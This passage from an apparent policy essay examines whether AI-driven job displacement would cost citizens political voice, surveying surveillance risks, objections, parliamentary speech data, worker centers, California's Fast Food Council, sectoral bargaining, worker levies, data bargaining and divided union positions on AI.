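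Communication is much cheaper now than when unions were growing, and people without jobs would have more time for politics. But the state might be watching them organize. In 1989 East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people, or one for every 180 residents, and still failed to stop the protests. Borretti expects AI to make it affordable to assign a highly capable analyst to every citizen. If so, a government could find the organizers before they gathered a crowd. How much this would matter in a democracy depends on whether courts and legislatures can still limit the data the government collects.

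### Objections

Some writers think elections will protect people even if no one needs their work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI systems, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment will be political. A retiree's vote already counts as much as a surgeon's. If most voters lost their jobs, a party that promised them an income should do well.

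History supports part of this objection. Black workers in the American South lost the vote even though the region's economy depended on them, while retirees keep the vote after they stop working. So people's political voice has not depended simply on whether their work is needed.

But if a president or prime minister loses an election and refuses to leave, the outcome depends on whether officials, judges and soldiers keep obeying the loser. Today these are people who have their own views and answer to their neighbors. Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to a government that has replaced most of them with AI, and less to one that has automated its offices and factories but kept human judges and officers.

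A second objection is that institutions tend to persist. Borretti considers this the most likely reason that powerful AI might not lead to disempowerment, because everyone with influence could have an interest in keeping the system going. But Borretti doubts that this arrangement would be secure, since democracy would survive out of habit after governments had stopped needing it.

Some evidence suggests that habit, or something like it, is strong in rich countries. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. AI could make many countries richer than that. But as Ross notes, their data left out the oil-rich states of the Middle East. The finding comes from countries that mostly became rich through their people's work, so it may not apply to countries that become rich without it.

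Other critics accept that ordinary people could lose influence but doubt that humans in general would. AI companies have human owners, who would expect the profits and could replace managers or systems that failed to deliver them. Politicians could win votes by opposing anything that obviously made people poorer. On this view, power would end up with a few shareholders and officials long before AI systems held it.

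Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism, arguing that AI systems will work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to supervise closely, and that companies that insist on supervision will lose out to those that don't. They may eventually be right, but the critics' version requires fewer changes from today. Amodei notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of the American economy, and that Elon Musk's, at roughly $700 billion in January 2026, is already a larger share.

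Most citizens would lose political voice in either case, but the remedies would differ. Governments have long experience of restraining rich people and their companies, as when the United States broke up Rockefeller's Standard Oil in 1911. Union history is also a better guide to the case in which rich people and their companies gain influence, because unions lost influence to other people, such as employers and campaign donors.

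### Displacement so far and how politicians discuss it

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. Amodei, who has warned about job losses more loudly than most business leaders, agreed in January 2026 that AI was probably not displacing workers. In November, Jacobs still described a major AI shock to the labor market as a possibility. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that forecasts differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable.

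The clearest early sign of displacement by AI concerns young workers. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported, from American payroll records, that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held up. Companies may have cut back on hiring beginners for other reasons, and the figures are more than a year old. If the pattern is real, however, AI could reduce hiring for years before many existing workers lose their jobs, much as European factories shrank by hiring fewer people.

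Wages could be a poor warning of lost leverage, because pay could keep rising while the economy came to depend less on people's work. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) reports that the share of American output paid to workers fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Yet it estimates that a falling share accounted for about 16% of the growth in real wages between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output enough to make up for workers' smaller share. Autor and Kausik warn that depending less on labor could still endanger democracy, even with rising wages, if workers own little of the capital.

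Politicians have started to discuss AI and work, but mostly as a matter of economic growth. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for AI-related terms in many languages, then used a language model to find the speeches that linked AI to work, which left 5,317. A person checked 538 speeches and found that the model had correctly classified whether they were about AI and work in 97.8% of cases.

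Such speeches rose from about 0.2% of the total in 2023 to about 0.6% in early 2026. Chueri and Törnberg then counted what the speakers wanted governments to do:

| Proposed response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Support investment in AI and its adoption | 55.2% |
| Regulate or restrict its use | 21.8% |
| Train workers | 20.6% |
| Compensate people who lose out | 2.3% |

Compensation included unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and basic income, so a narrow definition doesn't explain the low figure. The simplest explanation is that few people have lost jobs to AI so far, so no large group of displaced voters is asking for compensation. The figure therefore doesn't show that politicians would ignore such a group if it appeared.

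Parties differ more in how they describe AI than in how often they mention it. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear position presented AI as a threat to workers. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties presented it as an opportunity in 80% to 86% of theirs, while social democrats did both about equally often. (A speech could count in both categories.)

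The radical right's position is surprising, because earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for these parties. Their votes have not yet led the parties to raise the issue of displacement or oppose AI on their behalf. These workers may support the radical right for other reasons, such as immigration, and may not blame AI for their difficulties.

Jacobs's survey suggests this could change. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to call the political system "rigged", and the link was strongest among those who valued their work for its purpose, company or status. The survey can't show whether fear of AI caused this distrust or distrustful people were more afraid of AI. It does suggest that a party offering only money might not satisfy these workers. One worker in five would not leave their job even for a guaranteed income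 of 120% of their current pay.

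## Ways to rebuild political voice without bargaining power

In November 2012 about 200 fast-food workers in New York walked off their jobs for a day and demanded $15 an hour and a union. They didn't get the union, and hardly any American fast-food workers have a union contract even now, but many of them did get $15 an hour. Within four years California and New York had passed laws to raise their minimum wages to that level. The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for such laws, estimated in 2021 that the movement had won raises worth $150 billion for 26 million workers.

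Workers with very little economic leverage can gain political voice. The Fight for $15 began with one-day walkouts by a few hundred people, which cost the restaurant chains almost nothing. The movement used the walkouts to get attention and then took its case to legislators and voters. In 2020, 61% of Florida's voters approved a $15 minimum wage on the same day that Donald Trump carried the state.

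But the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) helped them, spending tens of millions of dollars on the campaign. That money came from the dues of janitors, care workers and government employees who had wages and contracts of their own. Anyone hoping to rebuild political voice without bargaining power has to explain who would pay for it, why people would join the organization, what it could do to those who ignored it, and whether it would still work if nobody needed its members' labor.

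### Worker centers

Worker centers have tried to operate without a union's income. They are local nonprofits that help low-paid workers, many of them immigrants, recover unpaid wages and campaign for better laws. Marty Manley, a labor organizer and former government official writing for the conservative think tank American Compass, cites a count of at least 246 active centers in the United States at the end of 2021. People usually come because an employer has cheated them, so they have little reason to stay once they have their money, and few pay dues.

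The political scientist Daniel Galvin studied these groups in *Alt-Labor and the New Politics of Workers' Rights* (2024). Many of them turned to legislation because helping one worker at a time changed so little, and they won laws on wage theft, minimum wages and working conditions against much richer opponents. Galvin attributes these wins to the groups' close ties to local communities and their flexibility. But he also describes the groups as small and poor, and says most depend on foundation grants that can end at any time.

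New laws also need enforcement. In an earlier study, Galvin found that minimum wage violations fell significantly in states that adopted the toughest penalties, such as making employers pay three times what they owed, and fell much less in states with weaker laws.

The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a group of Florida farmworkers, put pressure on employers by organizing consumer boycotts of the fast-food and grocery chains that bought the tomatoes its members picked. Those chains agreed to pay a small premium to support farmworkers and to buy only from farms that guarantee rights such as shade and water. People don't need jobs to organize a boycott, so people displaced by AI could use one too. But they would have little money of their own to withhold, so they would have to persuade others to stop buying.

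Victories at the ballot box can also be temporary. In 2024 Missouri voters approved a $15 minimum wage with yearly increases for inflation, along with paid sick leave. The next year the state legislature repealed the sick leave and the inflation increases.

Manley thinks unions should put more money into groups like these. He estimates that private-sector unions collect roughly $5 billion in dues a year but organize only 40,000 to 90,000 new workers. If they gave 1% of those dues to the 246 worker centers, each would get about $200,000 a year. That would be enough to pay two or three organizers, though the money would still come from wages.

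### California's Fast Food Council

SEIU wanted something more permanent than a single raise, so in 2021 it proposed a council through which California's fast-food workers and restaurant owners would negotiate standards for the whole industry. A 2022 law created such a council and allowed it to raise the industry's minimum wage to as much as $22 an hour, a limit that legislators added late (Fortune, 2022). Restaurant companies then collected enough signatures to force a referendum on the law, using the same right that Ohio's unions had used to save public-sector bargaining.

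The two sides settled in 2023. A new law set the wage at $20 from April 2024 for chains with at least 60 locations nationwide, and it created a weaker council. Four members represent businesses, four represent labor, and the governor appoints a neutral chair. The council can raise the wage each year by inflation or 3.5%, whichever is lower, and can develop standards for safety and working conditions.

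It has done almost none of this. A year after its first meeting, the council had barely agreed on how to run its meetings, according to CalMatters (2025), a news site that covers California politics. Franchise owners came to argue against further raises, but McDonald's and the other big chains mostly stayed away. The chair resigned in the spring of 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom did not appoint a new one. In May 2026, the council still had no chair and hadn't met in over a year (CalMatters, 2026). State law requires at least two meetings a year but doesn't specify who should enforce this. The council still costs the state more than $1 million, according to *California Fast Food Council Inactive Since February, Still Budgeted at $1.1 Million* (Cai, 2025).

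The delay has cost the workers money. CBS News' *Fast food workers urge more minimum wage increases* reported that the California Fast Food Workers Union, which SEIU set up in 2024, had asked for $20.70 an hour in 2025 and $21.40 in 2026. At 30 hours a week, the difference between $20 and $21.40 is almost $2,200 a year, though low inflation would probably have meant smaller raises.

California's general minimum wage has kept rising in the meantime because the law ties it to inflation. It will reach $17.40 in January 2027, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *With 2027 minimum wage increase, Newsom says CA puts 'working families first'* (2026). The fast-food wage was 25% above the general minimum when it took effect, but will be only 15% above it in January 2027. The inflation formula has protected workers better than a council with seats for their representatives, because it raises wages without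 anyone having to call a meeting.

SEIU funds most of the workers' side. The fast-food union has no right to bargain for a contract, and workers at the big chains get the $20 wage whether or not they join. If SEIU stopped its funding, the wage would remain in law, but few people would be left to demand the next increase.

A higher wage floor also doesn't help people without jobs, and it could encourage restaurants to automate. Researchers disagree about whether this one has cost jobs. A business-funded study pointed to 10,000 fewer fast-food jobs between June 2023 and June 2024, while researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found little effect after adjusting for seasonal changes and trends in other restaurants.

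Bharat Ramamurti, a former White House economic adviser, suggests in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* that councils like the fast-food one could set rules for AI in programming, finance and human resources, where few workers belong to unions. But fast-food workers got their council because a large union from other industries spent years fighting for it. Programmers would need a union like that to back them, or would have to build one themselves.

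### Bargaining for a whole industry

In sectoral bargaining, one or more unions negotiate with many employers at once, and the agreement binds every workplace in an industry or region. Industry standards boards, such as the Fast Food Council, are public bodies on which workers have seats, and they achieve a similar result.

Either arrangement has an advantage for dealing with AI, because it binds competing employers to the same terms. Suppose two insurers each employ 100 claims clerks at $60,000 a year, and software could do all the clerks' work for $1 million a year. If one insurer promises its union to keep the clerks and the other switches to software, the first will pay $5 million a year more. An agreement that binds both removes that disadvantage, so they may resist it less. But both would still pay the extra $5 million, and a foreign insurer that the agreement doesn't cover could undercut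 them.

Support for industry-wide bargaining has grown quickly among American unions. The AFL-CIO endorsed it for the first time in the summer of 2026, according to *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement* (Block and Sachs, 2026). That spring, about 70,000 rideshare drivers in Massachusetts won a union under a state law that voters approved in 2024. Block and Sachs call it the largest organizing victory since 1941. California has also given more than 800,000 drivers the right to unionize, and by August a union there had enough support to trigger recognition.

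These drivers may soon test whether such a union can survive automation. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in San Francisco and Los Angeles. A drivers' union could try to bargain over how fast the taxis spread, but an agreement on drivers' pay will matter less as the cars replace drivers.

States could pass these laws only because the companies treat drivers as independent contractors, whom federal labor law doesn't cover. The National Labor Relations Act prevents states from making their own bargaining rules for most private employees, a restriction called preemption. *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, a November 2026 paper from the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, proposes that Congress lift preemption for bargaining with several employers at once over AI and related technologies.

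Lynn Rhinehart, a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO, sees a danger in loosening these rules. Preemption has also stopped conservative states from passing anti-union laws, and Republicans fully control more states than Democrats do (Rhinehart, 2026, *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining*). The Roosevelt Institute's proposal is narrower than a general repeal because it covers only AI and related technology. But almost any change at work now involves software, so employers and states could argue for years about where the exception ends.

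California and New York passed laws to prepare for the possibility that the federal labor board stops working altogether. The laws would let the states take over the board's role in some circumstances. Federal district courts have blocked most of both laws for now, according to the Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2026), a Harvard center that Block and Sachs run.

Rhinehart also raises Olson's problem, that drivers have little reason to join if every driver gets the agreed pay. The French record suggests that many won't. Standards boards face the same difficulty and often have less power. Seattle's board for domestic workers and Nevada's for home care workers can only make recommendations. In Detroit, 150 workers in an industry can petition the city council to set up a board, which at least gives them a reason to organize for the petition.

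The Nation's *Silicon Valley's Offer of Sectoral Bargaining Is a Trick* argues more broadly that Swedish and German workers got good industry-wide agreements because they were already strong enough to create a crisis for employers, so copying the agreements without that strength won't achieve much. The Swedish employers who signed in 1938 had indeed been through years of costly strikes. But SEIU won California's $20 wage without being able to shut down McDonald's, so a law can sometimes give workers terms they could not have won by striking.

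The more traditional proposal is to strengthen ordinary collective bargaining. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief published in November 2026 with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups, notes that unions have already negotiated limits on electronic surveillance and protection against displacement. It supports the PRO Act, a bill to make organizing easier by, among other things, raising penalties for employers who break labor law and banning compulsory meetings at which they argue against unions. The House passed the bill in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never did.

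Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, and union supporters expect another attempt to pass the PRO Act. In These Times' *There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act* describes how the west coast dockworkers' union, the ILWU, questioned two candidates for Congress before supporting them. Both endorsed the bill, and both won. The union got those promises through organization, without threatening to close a port. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Trump could veto this one.

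The PRO Act would help workers use the leverage they have. It would make unions easier to form and ban the permanent replacement of strikers, one of the main reasons strikes became so risky. But it could not stop a company from replacing strikers with software that does their jobs well, and once the company no longer needed them, forming a union would lead to very little bargaining.

### A levy for worker organizations

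A levy could provide money without depending on anyone's ability to strike. In *Strike while AI is hot*, IPPR, a British think tank close to the Labour Party, proposes a "worker support levy" that would enroll workers automatically and build up a shared fund. Each worker would have a digital wallet to spend on union membership, training or legal help from accredited organizations. IPPR also wants employers to disclose their use of AI and consult workers before introducing it.

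This would solve part of the free-rider problem, because nobody could keep the money by refusing to contribute, but the wallet would bring some of the problem back. Suppose a worker has £150 a year to spend. Spending it on a training course benefits that worker alone, while giving it to a union that campaigns on AI benefits everyone a little. Olson would expect most people to take the course. A government that wanted to support political voice would have to reserve part of the money for representation.

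The source of the money matters even more. A levy of 0.5% of pay would raise £150 from someone earning £30,000 but nothing from someone without a job, so the fund would shrink just as people needed it. A levy on companies' profits or on their use of AI could keep growing as jobs disappeared. People without work could then have wallets too, although IPPR designed its plan for workers who move between jobs.

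Public money also gives the government power over those who receive it. Swedish unions quickly lost members after a government changed the rules for their unemployment insurance. A future minister could cut the levy or take accreditation away from an organization that criticized the government. An organization that relied only on this income could not defend itself by calling a strike.

### Bargaining over data

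AI companies may need people's information even if other employers no longer need their work. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that writers, researchers and ordinary users form coalitions to negotiate with AI companies over this information. The coalitions could ask for payment, limits on how the companies use the information, and regular reports.

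The argument's premise is that competition pushes the price of information toward zero, however much it cost to produce, because anyone can copy it for almost nothing. The companies best able to collect and process it then get most of the benefit. A single journalist who refuses permission has little effect, because one person's articles add little to a model trained on billions of pages. If most journalists refused together, AI companies would have a harder time getting recent news.

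Antitrust law is an obstacle for the many writers and artists who work for themselves. It lets employees bargain together through unions, but independent businesses that agree on a price may be breaking the law. Vincent and colleagues therefore want governments to say clearly which coalitions are legal. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have a lot of political influence. They also don't think freely available models would solve the problem, because people would still need capital to profit from them.

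Data bargaining is unusual among these proposals because it offers a new kind of leverage, but it has the weaknesses of a coal strike against a customer with a large stockpile. Companies already have copies of most of what people have published, so a coalition can withhold only what its members produce next. People outside the coalition may supply something similar. AI systems also increasingly learn from problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, which requires much less human writing.

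Local reporters, doctors with patient records and others whose information has no close substitute would probably earn the most from selling data to AI companies. Most people would get little. If AI companies paid a hypothetical $10 billion a year for data and American adults shared it equally, each would receive about $38. Nobody could live on that, but it is roughly twice AARP's annual dues. Data payments might therefore be more useful for funding an organization than for replacing wages.

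| | Who pays | Why people join | What it can do to those who ignore it | If members' labor isn't needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight for $15 | Members of SEIU | Hope of a raise, though most who benefit never join | Win laws and ballot measures | It could campaign for incomes, with another sponsor |
| Worker centers | Mainly foundations | Help with unpaid wages and other problems | Sue, boycott and lobby | They would need new services to offer |
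| Industry-wide bargaining | Union members | Some influence over terms that nonmembers also get | Enforce a binding agreement, and sometimes strike | There would be little to bargain over |
| Worker levy | Depends on what it taxes | Money to spend | Nothing by itself | It could last if the money didn't come from wages |
| Data bargaining | AI companies | A share of the payments | Withhold new information | It could work for information AI still needs |

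### Using leverage while it lasts

People who still have leverage could use it now to win formal political power that would last after the leverage is gone, or in Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, to turn de facto power into de jure power. Some workers have already used strikes to protect themselves against automation. Hollywood's writers struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI to write scripts. In October 2024 dockworkers on the American east coast struck for three days, and their next contract restricted automation at the ports. However, both groups protected only their own jobs, and only until their contracts expire.

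Sterri and Peder Skjelbred make a more ambitious proposal in their philosophy paper *Automation and Its Discontents*. They want labor movements to press for a lasting international ban on developing advanced AI. Their main aim is to prevent AI from causing human extinction, and they expect job losses to produce a larger movement than warnings about extinction could.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne suggested that campaigners for a ban should take advantage of AI accidents. Sterri and Skjelbred object that a serious accident may come too late or never, and that companies can describe a small one as a glitch they have fixed. Millions of lost jobs would be harder to explain away. Unions already have members in many countries, and small businesses afraid of being undercut might join them.

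If it worked, a ban would be the only one of these proposals to keep people's work necessary, preserving their leverage and wages. It would also mean giving up much of what advanced AI could do for medicine and living standards, and governments would have to enforce it for as long as anyone wanted to build the technology.

Sterri and Skjelbred think workers will unite only if displacement comes fast. If it comes slowly, governments can offer small concessions, and people who lose their jobs may blame themselves for not learning new skills. So they suggest that, in the short run, supporters of a ban might have to favor faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a basic income.

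Sterri and Skjelbred consider several objections. One is that letting people suffer to make them angry may be wrong. They accept that this is ethically dubious but think it is better than exploiting accidents, because most people consider automation a legitimate business decision that tends to make society richer. Another objection is that mass unemployment could bring an authoritarian government to power or leave skilled people angry enough to use AI for violence. They reply that companies have adopted AI slowly so far, so there is room to speed up adoption before reaching that point. The movement would also come too late if dangerous systems appeared before many people lost their jobs, but Sterri and Skjelbred think this is unlikely because investors want to see profitable products before they pay for more powerful ones.

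That last reply seems weak. Investors often pay for years of losses in the hope of later profits, and a company could use its best systems internally long before they replaced many workers elsewhere. The secrecy is also a problem. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the plan might fail if people learned of it, and a union could hardly ask its members to trust it while its allies worked to get them laid off.

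The proposal also depends on timing, since workers become more alarmed as machines take over but less able to stop production. Suppose their alarm equals the share of tasks that machines do, and political pressure equals alarm multiplied by the share of output a strike would stop. Using the earlier examples of the port, where one crew can stop everything, and the orchards, where each crew stops only its own work, the pressure would be:

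| Tasks done by machines | Port | In between (σ = 2) | Orchards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

In the middle column, pressure is *m*(1 − *m*²), where *m* is the machines' share of tasks, and it peaks when machines do about 58% of them. At the port, pressure keeps rising until machines take over the last task, then drops to zero. People's actual alarm doesn't follow a formula, and the writers struck before AI had replaced many of them. But nobody knows which column describes a whole economy, so a movement that waits for more harm could easily miss its best chance.

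### Where unions stand on AI

American unions are far from a joint campaign for a ban. Mills Rodrigo reported in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (December 2026) that local residents opposing new data centers had become the most visible opponents of AI, while unions were divided.

Construction unions have the clearest reason to support the AI industry, because their members build its data centers. Spending on data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026. Without data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June would have been nearly 8% lower than a year earlier. A local of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers in northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of apprentices. In March a coalition of 14 construction unions announced a training partnership with OpenAI, and in April a labor agreement for a huge OpenAI and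 Oracle data center in Michigan. Unions that build data centers have also led the fight against state and national proposals to halt or slow construction.

These electricians probably have more leverage over AI than any other American workers, because companies can't run their models without buildings and power. But like the last crew at the imaginary port, they have little reason to strike for strangers, such as call-center workers. The ILWU shows that well-paid workers sometimes do, but its leaders had spent decades preparing members for it.

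The American Federation of Teachers has joined Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in a program to train teachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, doesn't support a national halt to data center construction, although she appeared at the event where Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill for one. A union may reasonably think its members will be safer if they know how to use the technology and have some say in how schools adopt it. But accepting the companies' help may make it harder for the union to oppose them later.

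Office workers have more to fear from AI, and their union has been blunter. After a political coordinator for the Virginia electricians defended data centers in the New York Times, the president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union replied in the Guardian that unions should unite against building them. The AFL-CIO represents unions on both sides, and its leaders have been reluctant to join the opposition.

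An electrician with steady work and a clerk who expects to lose a job want different things, and their unions represent each of them fairly well. But the resulting division among unions makes organized labor a poor substitute for an organization that speaks for everyone AI might displace.

### Public concern and Congress

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said it was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Gallup found that seven in ten opposed building an AI data center in their area, according to Mills Rodrigo.

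Congress has not passed a law to match. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow, which is close to what the 64% seem to want. The act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

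Politicians may be slow to act on public concern about AI for reasons other than indifference. People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without basing their vote on it. Ramamurti cites polling by Blue Rose Research that ranked AI among voters' lower-tier concerns, though it was rising faster than any other issue and already stood above child care, abortion and guns. The 64% also don't agree on a remedy. Some may want safety tests, others protection for their jobs, and others only less noise in their neighborhood. Legislation is also often slow. Congress created Social Security almost six years after the stock market crash of 1929, even though far more people were out of work then than AI has displaced.

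Voters had more effect where they could decide a specific question themselves. Several measures against data centers succeeded in the November 2026 elections. Their organizers could focus on one building site and one vote, much as Ohio's unions had focused on one law. They didn't need to stop any work, though construction unions often opposed them. No national organization yet does the same for people who fear losing their jobs to AI, and it isn't clear who would pay the dues to fund one.
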